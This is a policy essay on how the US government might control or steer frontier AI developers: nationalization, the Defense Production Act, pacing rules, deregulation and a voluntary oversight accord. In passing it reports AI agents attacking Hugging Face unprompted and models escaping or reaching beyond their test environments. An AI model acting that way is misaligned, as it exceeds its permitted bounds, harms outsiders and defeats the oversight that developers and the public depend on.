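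Whether soft nationalization has begun depends on how broadly one defines it. Cheng and Katzke's list includes incident reports and one-off contracts, which are accepted in many industries that no one calls nationalized. If those count, the forecast is almost certain to come true. A stricter definition would require government control over a company's main decisions. Voluntary testing doesn't meet that definition, and the clearest case so far, the Commerce Department's reported use of export controls on two of Anthropic's models, lasted 18 days.

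Politicians have also begun to discuss government ownership of shares in AI companies. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Trump told reporters in June 2026 that a public partnership in the companies "would be a beautiful thing", a position close to Bernie Sanders's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then suggested that the leading developers each give the government a 5% stake, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. The government's 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel is a precedent, but a deal with the AI companies would need Congress's approval.

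Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalization usually begins with stakes like these and so has already begun. But a small stake brings little control. One of Kalash's suggestions, non-voting shares, would give the public part of the profits but no say over what a model may do. A government that owned such shares might even hesitate to pass rules that lowered their price.

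Ackerman (2026) wants the state to go much further, and in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* calls for the American left to campaign for expropriating the companies. Adam Thierer writes in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution produces calls for sweeping political control. If he is right, such calls are poor evidence that a takeover is coming. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, Altman has said that AGI might be better as a government project, but that this "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory".

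### The Commission's AGI programme

The idea of a state programme reached Congress five months after Aschenbrenner's essay. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was for Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. All twelve commissioners approved the report, though the Commission can only advise Congress. They set a high bar for AGI, saying it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

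The commissioners asked Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to provide the money. They also wanted the Secretary of Defense to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in the federal system for defense orders, so that suppliers had to fill those orders first.

Despite the name, the commissioners did not propose that federal employees build AGI. Michael Kuiken, who had suggested the idea to his colleagues, told Axios that "it has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. He said that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also been contracts with industry. Such a programme might speed up AI development, but it would give the government more control only if officials wrote that control into the contracts and the companies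 accepted it.

When asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks and said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government. He had told the other commissioners to assume that at any time they would be surprised by how advanced China was. That assumption may be prudent, but it would justify the same programme even if China was not putting AGI first, as participants in the 2025 Capitol forum thought.

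### Who controlled earlier inventions

Supporters of the claim that governments don't leave such technologies in private hands rely heavily on one historical example, the atomic bomb. A research fellow's study on the Effective Altruism Forum used a larger sample of 27.5 cases from between 1880 and 2023. Another researcher, Bill Anderson-Samways, had compiled them from kinds of technology that might resemble AGI. One kind was general-purpose technologies, which start with much room for improvement and end up in use across the economy. The cases include the automobile, the computer, the laser and the first synthetic virus.

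The author counted the U.S. government as in control of a technology if it could make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment just before the technology first succeeded. If an invention had several developers under different arrangements, the author gave it a fraction, such as 0.33 for the computer. By this test, the government controlled 7.7 of the 27.5 cases, or 28%.

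The rate was 35% during the world wars and the Cold War, compared with 19% in other years. It was 38% among projects that cost as large a share of the economy as a multibillion-dollar project would today, compared with 24% among cheaper ones. Frontier AI is expensive, and relations with China may come to resemble a cold war, so both comparisons support the view that the state will take control.

The author calls all these figures exploratory guesses, with good reason. Only eight of the projects were expensive, and the government controlled three of them. Reclassifying one of those three would cut the 38% to 25% and remove nearly all of the difference. The dataset has no consistent rule for which stage of development counts as the invention, and it omits obvious cases such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The author also classified the Manhattan Project's staff as government employees, although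 Kuiken describes the project as contracts with industry.

Even as a rough estimate, 28% makes it hard to argue that governments always take control of important technologies. Aschenbrenner would reply that most of the list is irrelevant, since he compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons, not the internet. The dispute then depends on whether officials will come to see AI as a weapon, which a base rate can't settle. The study also follows each technology only until it first succeeds, so it would count AGI as a private invention even if the government took it over from a company a week later.

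### The Defense Production Act and the steel seizure case

A President who wanted to take control quickly would probably look first to the Defense Production Act. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic, but according to Lawfare it had apparently dropped the threat by the end of the week. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), by law professor Alan Rozenshtein, examines what the Act would allow.

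The government regularly uses the Defense Production Act to put defense orders first. The President can also require a company to accept a contract, and when he allocates supplies and services, he can attach whatever conditions he thinks national defense needs. Officials used allocation to ration copper and aluminum during the Korean War but have barely used it since. The Biden administration used a milder part of the Act, which covers gathering information, to demand safety-test reports.

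Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the allocation power, read literally, could let the government claim so much of the country's computing power for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. The companies would keep their owners but could no longer do their main work. She adds that experts dispute whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

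Forcing a company to change its model is harder to justify. Rozenshtein finds nothing in the Act that clearly lets the government demand a product the company doesn't make, and federal regulations normally let a firm reject an order for an item it doesn't supply. A model retrained without its safeguards looks like a new product. The Supreme Court is also sceptical when officials claim vast powers based on vague wording, and it recently struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs on that ground.

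The Defense Production Act already contained a procedure for taking property when Truman seized the steel mills, but the government conceded in *Youngstown* that he had not followed it. That part of the Act has since lapsed.

Under Justice Jackson's scheme, a priority order for an existing model would have strong legal support, since Congress has plainly authorised such orders. The legality of forced retraining, or of a claim on most of the country's chips, would depend on whether a court accepted a broad reading of the Act. If it did not, the President would be acting without authority from Congress, as Truman was. An order to seize OpenAI and run it would be closest to Truman's and the most likely to fail. The law firm Jones Walker also sees a *Youngstown* problem in compelling a developer to remove safety controls built into its product, as opposed to compelling it to sell the product.

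The ruling restrains a President who acts alone, but Congress could still authorise a takeover, though the Constitution would require the government to compensate the owners. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. The Cairo Review interprets this as early contingency planning. Any such bill would need 60 votes in the Senate, and the companies are worth so much that the cost of compensation alone might deter members.

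Officials may not need to win in court. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who observes that a possible power is sometimes enough leverage. A company that defies an order under the Act risks criminal penalties.

The Act could also help companies that wanted to cooperate. In June 2026 Trump invoked its section on voluntary agreements between government and industry to ease bottlenecks in munitions production, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* explains that such agreements let firms work together in ways that might otherwise be anti-competitive. AI laboratories that wanted to pool their research might seek the same protection, and Aschenbrenner thought The Project could begin with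 a merger of roughly that kind.

Presidents of both parties have stretched the Act well beyond weapons. Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act* that it has become a general tool of economic intervention under an ever-wider definition of national defense. Congress must renew it periodically, and the extension Rozenshtein described ran only through September 2026. The administration evidently still regards it as available, since Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026), published in late October, summarises its use to support oil production and refining.

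### Whether ownership is necessary and researchers would stay

A commenter named Akash told Cheng and Katzke that their case against full nationalization was the least convincing part of their post. Akash argued that if officials became frightened enough of superintelligence, they would get around the legal and economic obstacles, and the result would be nationalization or something indistinguishable from it. One of the two replied that controlling frontier AI is different from owning it, and that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control, such as control over cyber operations, weapons and China's access. The same author also thought that officials might take three to five years to become as worried as AI safety researchers, and would use partial measures in the meantime. In that case, soft nationalization could be a step towards a takeover.

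Aschenbrenner's best argument for direct command is that it could speed up decisions. He imagines a week in which safety measurements on the next model look ambiguous and intelligence agencies report that China has stolen the current one. Someone must decide whether to delay training by three months. A regulator with the power to inspect and license might not decide in time. But he admits he isn't confident that a government project would handle it competently either.

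A takeover could also drive away the people who make a laboratory valuable. The Cairo Review raises this problem about China, where a nationalized laboratory that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to computing power. In another of Cheng and Katzke's scenarios, China and Saudi Arabia hire away hundreds of American researchers in 2027 with salaries in the tens of millions of dollars, and Washington responds with travel restrictions and more money. Cheng and Katzke note that forcing researchers to work for the state would amount to conscription and be unprecedented.

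Aschenbrenner expects researchers to join a government project out of duty, even though he thinks they would face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Manhattan Project scientists accepted harsh restrictions during a world war. Nobody has asked AI researchers to accept such restrictions in peacetime, when other employers would be competing to hire them. But their bargaining power may not last. Aschenbrenner expects AI to have automated most of their work by the time superintelligence arrives, so a government that waited until then would need far fewer of them.

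## The view that law can steer private developers

Aschenbrenner wrote that regulation might be enough if AI advanced slowly. Many people who work at AI companies think law could slow its progress while leaving the companies in private hands. They argue that a developer might prefer a slower, safer pace but would lose to its rivals if it slowed down alone, so only a rule that binds all developers can get any of them to slow down. Economists call this a collective action problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes it as a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known form of the problem, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off.

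### A race between two companies

Suppose Northlake, the invented developer, has one rival, Redfern. Each company can race or "pace", the industry's word for taking extra time over safety. The invented numbers below are each company's overall gains, counting profit and its own losses from any accident. Northlake's number comes first.

| | Redfern paces | Redfern races |
|---|---|---|
| Northlake paces | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
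| Northlake races | 8, 1 | 4, 4 |

If Redfern paces, Northlake gets 8 by racing and 6 by pacing. If Redfern races, Northlake gets 4 by racing and 1 by pacing. Whatever Redfern does, Northlake does better by racing, and the same is true for Redfern. So both race and each gets 4, although each would get 6 if both paced. A mutual promise to pace doesn't help, because each company gains by breaking it.

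Now suppose a law imposes a penalty of 4 on any company that races.

| | Redfern paces | Redfern races |
|---|---|---|
| Northlake paces | 6, 6 | 1, 4 |
| Northlake races | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If Redfern paces, Northlake now gets 6 by pacing and 4 by racing. If Redfern races, Northlake gets 1 by pacing and 0 by racing. Both companies pace, and neither pays the penalty.

The penalty works this reliably only if it is larger than 3, the amount Northlake gains by racing when Redfern also races. With a penalty of 2.5, Northlake would pace only if it expected Redfern to do the same, so the two companies could still end up racing if they distrusted each other. The numbers also cover only the two companies. An accident could hurt people with no stake in either, so a pace that suits both might still be too fast for the public.

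### What the argument assumes

For the law to work, someone has to be able to detect breaches. If regulators catch only half of them, a penalty of 4 deters no more than a penalty of 2, so the law would need a penalty above 6. It can also be hard to say what counts as racing. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic has postponed its next model's pretraining, the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, but has continued smaller-scale research. A regulator enforcing a slowdown would have to decide whether to allow that research.

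The companies must also believe that the government will impose the penalty. If Northlake thinks there is an even chance that a friendly administration would drop the case, the necessary penalty doubles again, to more than 12. In September 2026, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", the blogger Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A developer could reasonably doubt that his administration would punish it for going too fast.

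For the law to work, foreign rivals must either face similar rules or be far behind. Suppose a foreign company close behind the two American ones cuts their gains from pacing together from 6 each to 3. Northlake could then get 8 by racing alone, which leaves 4 after a penalty of 4, so the penalty would no longer deter it. A larger penalty would deter it, but each company would then get 3, less than the 4 it could have had if both raced.

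Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If American progress slowed to half its current speed and Chinese progress didn't change, a six-month lead would last a year and a twelve-month lead would last two years. Either lead would last longer if Chinese developers advance partly by copying American models, since they would have less to copy. Amodei also wants to protect the lead with export controls.

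### Who wants a binding rule

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted a way to slow down if it ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), rather than an immediate slowdown. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down alone.

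The letter soon had 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording, and OpenAI endorsed the letter in a statement that the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

Amodei went further in September. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. But he believed an extra year or two of safety research with current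 models could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that developers in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He warned that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Antitrust law, for example, can treat an agreement between competitors to hold back their products as a conspiracy against customers.

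Altman agreed that pacing was needed and promised to admit evaluators too, while Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlined a federal law that would require testing and evaluators and limit how fast AI could improve itself.

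OpenAI had published its own federal blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on 2 June. The company wrote that no single developer should decide the pace of AI, and it asked for enforceable consequences when companies break safety and reporting rules. The proposed rules would punish a company for hiding a danger but not for developing AI too fast. OpenAI also wanted CAISI, the federal testing office, to evaluate the most capable models before release once the office had enough staff and expertise. Under the proposal, CAISI could only recommend changes, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline.

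On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the limits would come from an agreement between developers, with no specific role for government. OpenAI did not say who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement, so Northlake and Redfern would regard it as a promise without a penalty.

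Rob Wiblin, who hosts podcasts for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks companies need the extra time most when models are around human level, so they can test those models before stronger ones exist. He suggests that the new Congress begin with popular measures, riders on annual bills, confirmation votes and hearings at which company staff testify under oath. But he thinks these would do no more than get around Trump's veto, and that stronger law will probably require another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack. Like Amodei, he wants careful legislation now, but he also expects that a severe enough event could make the public angry enough to want to obstruct the companies.

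### What companies have done without a law

In February 2026 Anthropic removed a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. Transformer covered the change under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses*. The argument predicts this behavior from a company in Northlake's position. With a large lead, the company can slow down and stay ahead, but with a close rival it expects the payoff of 1.

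Amodei later defended continued AI development in his November essay, calling a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei never explains why Anthropic would recognise that point, or why it would then stop. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI says Anthropic's lobbying is consistent with a company that wants to race towards self-improving AI with as little democratic oversight as possible.

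The dropped pledge is consistent with both accounts. A company might drop it because it wanted to pause but couldn't afford to, or because it had never much wanted to pause. Either way, it shows that a voluntary promise is unreliable once keeping it becomes expensive, but only the first kind of company would welcome a law.

Some companies have since slowed down on their own, which is never the best choice in the first payoff table. OpenAI paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again in September, and later said that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it often made such decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards.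 Anthropic moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, and said no incident had caused the delay.

A company can have selfish reasons to be careful, since a model that attacks outsiders also harms the business that built it. Amodei calls another incentive a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Suppose that in the invented race, a reputation for safety adds 1 to whatever a company gets by pacing. Northlake would still do better by racing, getting 8 instead of 7 if Redfern paced and 4 instead of 2 if Redfern raced. The incentive would have to be more than three times as strong to remove the need for a law.

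A gap in Anthropic's own plans is the clearest sign of how much competition matters. The company now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Amodei wants the law to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days. If he means it, competition has cut the wait by at least three-quarters. But he risks little by asking for a law that may never pass, so his proposal is weaker evidence than the 14-day wait.

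### The proposed tools

A safety plan sets out which dangers a company will test for, what protections it will use, and what results would make it hold a model back. California already requires frontier developers to publish such plans. Amodei would also require companies to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally. A rule that applied only at release would have come too late for the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI's agents carried out from a test environment.

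An outside auditor checks whether the company is following its plan. OpenAI proposes an annual audit by an independent firm that the developer hires. A company can train, release and replace a model within a year, so Amodei also wants evaluators who work inside the company all the time. He and Altman have promised to let them in, but thezvi reports that the companies have not given them full employee access, partly to protect trade secrets. Thezvi also worries that a company could technically comply with a rule requiring risk reports while revealing little.

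The government learns from incident reports when something has gone wrong, such as a model behaving dangerously or someone stealing its weights (the numbers that training produces, which are needed to run a copy). OpenAI's blueprint, published a month before the Hugging Face attack, calls for reports on incidents involving "deployed models". Read strictly, that wording might not cover an attack by a model still in testing.

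Officials also need some power to act on what they learn. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and said that the government should be able to block or reverse a release. He would limit this power to four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others) and add protections against political favouritism. The FRONTIER Act would go further in one respect, by letting the Commerce Department suspend development as well as release in an emergency.

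A slow agency holds up the company under a licensing system, because a model stays off the market until officials approve it. With an emergency power, the company can go ahead until officials stop it, so the agency's delay exposes the public to risk instead.

The waiting period would directly limit recursive self-improvement. Suppose a new model can help build its successor in 60 days. A company could then go through about six generations a year without a wait, or about three with a 60-day wait. If automation later cut the building time to ten days, it could go through about 36 generations a year without the wait but only five with it. The wait would therefore slow development more as AI does more of the work. But Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, calls the proposed periods "too fast", according to Common Dreams, and says that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop AI progress from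 accelerating dramatically. Even five generations a year could bring a great deal of progress if each were much more capable than the last.

### Rules that suit the companies asking for them

Critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, says that frontier developers can afford many lawyers and will write rules that keep everyone else out, according to Freedom Bunker. Compliance costs could keep smaller companies out. A $50 million testing programme would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion, but 10% of the revenue of one earning $500 million.

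Amodei and OpenAI reply that their rules would cover only the most capable models. The rules would not apply to startups that build products on someone else's model, or to most small developers. The burden would be heaviest for a challenger just reaching the frontier, which would bear the full cost before it had the leaders' revenue. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would mainly slow the companies already in front, including Anthropic, so it would be a poor way to hold back smaller rivals.

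Companies can also capture regulation by asking for weak rules. According to Bullock, the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft in October 2026. It would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if the model threatened imminent catastrophe. Amodei now says states should be largely free to adopt stronger protections. As a test, Bullock suggests that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports the bill.

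Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), doubts that evaluators inside a company would stay independent. He notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators on similar salaries would depend on the industry's money, and evaluators on much less would soon apply for industry jobs. But he also observes that supervisors inside banks can do their work because the government requires them to be there and can fine the bank. His objection therefore counts heavily against evaluators whom companies admit voluntarily, but much less against a law that requires companies to admit publicly paid evaluators.

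### Rules for the wrong technology

Amodei himself once thought it was too early for detailed rules. In his June essay, he recalled that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could foresee biological weapons and misbehaving AI but didn't know what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. A law passed then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers, so the company supported disclosure rules instead. He believes the risks are now clear enough for Congress to require tests and let officials block a model.

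Some of the measurements such a law would need are still poor. A threshold based on training compute becomes outdated as methods improve. If the compute needed for the same result halved each year, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁶ in two years, and a rule covering only models above 10²⁶ would no longer apply to it. OpenAI prefers perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word in a text. But according to Diario TI, Pachocki has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning.

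Congress could respond by putting duties in the statute and leaving the tests to an agency that can revise them. OpenAI recommends something similar for CAISI, which would take on new responsibilities as it gained staff and expertise. The law would then go out of date more slowly, but regulators would still lack a reliable test. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can yet determine how dangerous a model may become. They fear that companies would carry on dangerously with official approval.

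Waiting for better measurements is also risky. Wiblin expects that if Congress acts in the weeks after a disaster, the typical legislator involved will know much less about AI than those working on it now. He therefore wants people to draft legislation in advance, while they have time to get it right.

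## The view that government should clear the way

Some officials think that because good rules for AI are hard to write, government should write very few. They believe government can speed AI up or slow it down, and can affect whether American or Chinese companies lead. But they think it is bad at guiding what developers invent, and mostly causes delay when it tries.

These officials see being ahead in AI as a way of steering it. A country that buys American chips and models takes on some of the choices their makers built in. George Mason University's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (2025) quotes President Trump's order seeking worldwide adoption of American "AI technologies, standards, and governance models". In September 2026 he said of the race with China that "you're probably not going to have a second place", according to IANS's *Trump,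 tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

How much a delay matters depends on how close the nearest rival is. If American developers are six months ahead, a 30-day test that stopped all their work would use up a sixth of their lead. A test that delayed only the release, while engineers kept working on the next model, would use up much less of it. Anyone who believes that second place is worth nothing may object even to that smaller delay.

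### Removing barriers

Trump adopted this approach on 23 January 2025, three days into his second term. His order *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to review everything agencies had done under President Biden's AI order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered American "global AI dominance". It gave the budget office 60 days to rewrite two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. A group of presidential advisers, including the venture capitalist David Sacks, had 180 days to write an action plan.

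The order called Biden's policies barriers but did not name a product they had delayed. Biden required developers to report safety-test results, and the reports took time to prepare, but developers did not need approval to release a model.

The White House published the resulting plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. Sacks and his co-authors wrote in the introduction that the AI race was "America's to win". The law firm Goodwin (2025) noted that the plan compares the AI race to the space race. At the launch, Trump said that innovators should be "rewarded with a green light, not strangled with red tape", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out 'Winning the AI Race' action plan*.

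The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), archived by AGORA, calls for agencies to find regulations that hinder AI and repeal or revise them. The administration would also review the FTC's Biden-era investigations and try to change past settlements that "unduly burden AI innovation". Regulators would set up "sandboxes", where companies could quickly try out AI tools if they agreed to share the results. The law firm McDermott, in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, describes these goals as nonbinding, so they change nothing until an agency or Congress acts on them.

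Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, wants to remove state rules too. S&P Global (2025) lists him with Trump and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce as supporters of a moratorium on state and local AI rules. He tried and failed to advance a compromise version in the Senate in 2025, according to the trade publication CFO Dive.

The plan gives a reason to doubt that fewer rules always mean faster progress. The White House thought slow adoption in large organisations was holding AI back more than any shortage of models. It blamed complex regulation, but also distrust and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". A hospital that doesn't know who is liable for an AI system's mistakes may put off buying one, and a clear rule could help it decide sooner.

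The administration still wants to direct what developers build. The plan would limit federal contracts for large language models to developers whose systems are "free from top-down ideological bias". TIME reported that Trump announced an order to the same effect at the launch. He was using the government's power as a customer to influence the content of models, which supporters of this view usually warn against.

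### Permits, power, land and exports

A developer can't train a larger model until it has somewhere to put the chips and enough electricity to run them. Another of Trump's July 2025 orders sped up permits for large AI construction projects. The Action Plan also recommended opening federal land to data centres and the power plants that supply them, and exempting some data-centre work from full federal environmental review. To provide more electricity, it recommended developing new nuclear and geothermal power and keeping existing plants from closing early.

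A faster permit speeds up a project only if the project is waiting for that permit. Suppose Northlake, the invented developer, plans a data centre that needs a 12-month federal review and a grid connection that takes 30 months. If both start at once, cutting the review to three months doesn't open the data centre any sooner, because the grid connection still takes 30 months. If the utility won't start work until the review is over, the same cut moves the opening from month 42 to month 33.

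The President can't remove every obstacle. Local governments usually decide on zoning, and states regulate most utilities that serve local customers. In a Quinnipiac University poll cited by Hindustan Times, 73% of respondents said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen, quoted in the Washington Examiner, says some environmental advocates warn that faster federal permitting weakens impact assessments and community participation. People who feel shut out of a federal review may take their objections to court or to the city council, where they could cause a longer delay.

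Abroad, the administration promotes "full-stack" exports, which are packages of chips, models and applications. A foreign government that built its public services on such a package would find it expensive to switch to a Chinese supplier later. The administration would rather spread American standards this way than set up international regulators. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the U.N. Security Council in September 2026 that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*.

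### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Officials who oppose binding rules still need some way to deal with dangerous models. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed a voluntary agreement for this purpose, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

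The accord asks each company to set up four layers of oversight:

1. Technical controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes a separate assessment.
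4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The promise about hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments in tests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Government has no role in any of the four layers. The accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could pass their audits after very different tests. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which might reduce the differences. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no penalty for a company that skips a layer.

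Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Alex Karp of the software company Palantir attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, so its absence from the accord doesn't mean it refuses outside scrutiny.

The accord could still have some legal effect. The law firm Arnold & Porter observes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. In a negligence case, a court might ask why a developer had no outside auditor when its competitors had promised to use one. The signatories also wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

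### Renaming AI

On the same day, Trump signed an order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in new federal documents. The order's stated reason is that modern systems do more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence. A week earlier, Trump had told the U.N. General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk.

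Hindustan Times described the name change as an attempt to improve AI's public image. In the Quinnipiac poll, 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails. If a new name made people less hostile to data centres, it would make them easier to build, but it wouldn't lower electricity bills.

For now, the new term covers exactly what the old one did. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* reproduces the statutory definition, which includes any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" to meet objectives set by people. An ordinary spam filter fits that description, so an agency that follows the order should call it super intelligence. This could matter in legislation, because a bill that used the order's definition would cover a vast number of everyday products, while a bill on superintelligence in the researchers' sense would cover few existing systems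 or none.

The order imposes no obligations on private companies and has no penalties, according to Arnold & Porter. But Trump has posted that the White House considers anyone who still says "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". The new definition that his science adviser had to propose by late November could matter more, because if Congress adopted it, it could change which products existing laws cover.

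### The $600 billion estimate

Some supporters of this view also argue that removing rules would help the federal budget. Trevor Wagener is chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. In *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (CCIA, 2025), he estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035.

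He had estimated the saving at up to $269 billion six months earlier, in *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (CCIA, 2025). The two estimates use the same method with different assumptions.

| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain from using AI | 25% | 15% |
| Extra AI adoption due to preemption | 20% | 20% |
| Saving on $1.3 trillion of contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
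| Extra GDP | $120 billion every year | $47 billion in 2026, rising to $659 billion in 2035 |
| Share of extra GDP collected in tax | 17% | 17.3% |
| Extra tax revenue | $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | $269 billion | $600 billion |

To estimate the contract saving in November, Wagener multiplied 15% by 20% to get 3%, and assumed that competition would make contractors pass the whole saving on to the government. But the 3% is right only if preemption brings AI to an extra 20 of every 100 workers. If 40 of every 100 already used AI and their number rose by 20%, to 48, the productivity gain would be 1.2% and the saving about $16 billion.

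The tax revenue makes up most of the total and depends on a much bolder assumption. Wagener took his figure for extra GDP from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group that expects AI to raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. That forecast covers AI's whole effect on the economy, but Wagener credited all of it to preemption. His calculation therefore implies that without preemption AI would add nothing to GDP before 2036. Yet he wrote that conflicting state rules would probably push "most" of the domestic benefits, not all, beyond the ten-year period. If preemption caused a tenth of the gain, the extra tax revenue would be $56 billion.

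The Penn Wharton researchers themselves estimated that AI could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years, but warned that it was too early to project the effect, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Wagener expects a single policy to raise 40% more than that in revenue, though the comparison isn't exact because deficits depend on spending as well as tax.

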